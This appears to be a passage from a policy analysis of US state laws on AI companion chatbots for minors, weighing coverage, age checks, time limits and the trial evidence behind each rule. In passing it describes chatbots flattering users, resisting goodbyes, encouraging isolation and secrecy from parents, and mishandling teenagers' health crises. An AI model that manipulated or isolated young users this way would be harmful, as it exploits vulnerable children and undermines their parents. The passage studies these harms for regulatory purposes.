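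JCOTS supports broad coverage. It concludes that separating AI companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint", because the risks come from the language model and the design, however the product is marketed. It cites a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in which ChatGPT was the preferred companion, at 78%. A law limited to products sold as companions would therefore miss much of the use that concerns legislators.

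The distinction between general assistants and companion products may still help in judging the size of the risk. JCOTS cites a test of 25 chatbots in simulated adolescent health emergencies, in which general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companion products. The test measured safety in a crisis, not dependence, but it suggests that regulators with little money should inspect companion products first.

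Broad coverage also has drawbacks. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the New York bill would also cover homework tutors, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The final exemptions help only tools that can't discuss anything outside their purpose, so a tutor that also chats about a pupil's day would still be covered. JCOTS suggests exempting chatbots by their design instead, such as those that keep no memory between conversations or can't be used for more than three hours at a stretch. This fits the aim better than exemption by purpose, although someone could become attached in less than three hours.

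### The case against bans, age checks and time limits

Ambrose (2026) makes the opposing case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides show a need for regulation, but thinks legislators are copying measures that already work badly for social media. Ambrose argues that bans would cut children off from useful tools, and that checking everyone's age would make adults hand over more personal information. The paper also advises against time limits, scapegoating sycophancy and promoting the "addiction" narrative.

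Ambrose wants devices to offer parents an optional "child flag" that would tell apps and websites the user is underage. Parents would set it once, and chatbots would not have to collect identity documents. But the flag would protect only children whose parents switch it on, and a lonely teenager may be less likely than others to have a parent who does.

The objection to age checks applies most strongly to New York. A company there can't accept a user's word that she is an adult, but it must offer at least one way to check age that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous. California relies largely on age information from the device or app store, which is closer to Ambrose's flag. A California company can also skip age checks by giving every user most of the protections meant for children.

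The evidence on time limits partly supports Ambrose. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the groups assigned versions that led them to talk for longer were no more dependent. A two-hour limit could still protect a child's sleep, even if it didn't reduce her dependence. Ambrose and California have similar positions on parental controls. Ambrose praises a federal bill that would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications. California also leaves the final choice on time and notifications to parents, but the restrictions are on by default.

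Most young users of companion chatbots probably aren't addicted, and the word "addiction" can make ordinary enthusiasm sound like an illness. But some teenagers describe trying to quit and failing, and a law can address their difficulty without assuming it is common.

### Evidence and analogy with social media

Bans on chatbots claiming to have feelings have the best support. Warmer chatbots increased separation distress in Kirk's trial and closeness in Kim's experiment, though neither study tested claims of feeling separately. Because attachment in Kirk's trial peaked at moderate warmth, a ban on excessive praise may remove the most effusive chatbots but leave the moderately warm ones that adults found hardest to give up. Washington's list also omits a more basic feature, speaking in the first person. The privacy campaigner Jon Pincus told legislators that it was the chatbots' most powerful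 technique (Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*), though no trial has shown this.

The evidence for rules on how chatbots handle goodbyes comes from an audit and an experiment with adults. It supports the rules as a way to protect the user's choice to leave, but not as a remedy for dependence. The evidence for banning chatbots from encouraging isolation and secrecy is mostly testers' transcripts and unproven allegations. These bans need less evidence than the other rules because a child loses very little when a chatbot can't tell her to hide things from her parents.

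The rules on notifications, rewards, time limits and breaks are based much more on experience with social media. California's governor signed SB 1119 on the same day as a law against infinite scroll and autoplay for under-16s. In his office's *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, the bill's author, Steve Padilla, cited "the consequences of our inaction towards the dangers posed by social media". According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, the governor likewise presented her state's law as building on its rules for addictive feeds. None of the trials with companion chatbots tested whether removing notifications, streaks or long sessions reduces dependence.

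Kirk's trial suggests that switching off a chatbot's memory would do little to reduce attachment, at least in adults. But SB 1119 gives another reason to restrict it, the risk that memory will weaken safety measures over time. Repeated notices that a chatbot is artificial have weak support as a remedy for dependence, given the results of Fogg and Nass's flattery experiment.

Washington's legislature rejected part of the analogy. It found that chatbots can imitate affection in a way that social media and video games can't, so its list deals mostly with what a chatbot writes. JCOTS argues that with social media, voluntary promises failed while governments waited for proof. That is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it isn't evidence that a particular feature causes dependence, especially since JCOTS calls the research linking social media to harm in children "largely inconclusive"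 on causes across the population.

Researchers could use the new laws to gather some of the missing evidence. Oregon will restrict reward systems from January 2027, while neighbouring Washington has no equivalent rule, so researchers could measure dependence among teenagers in both states before and after that date. They would have to take the first measurements within the next four weeks. The comparison would be imperfect because the two laws differ in other ways, and it would fail if companies removed their streaks nationwide.
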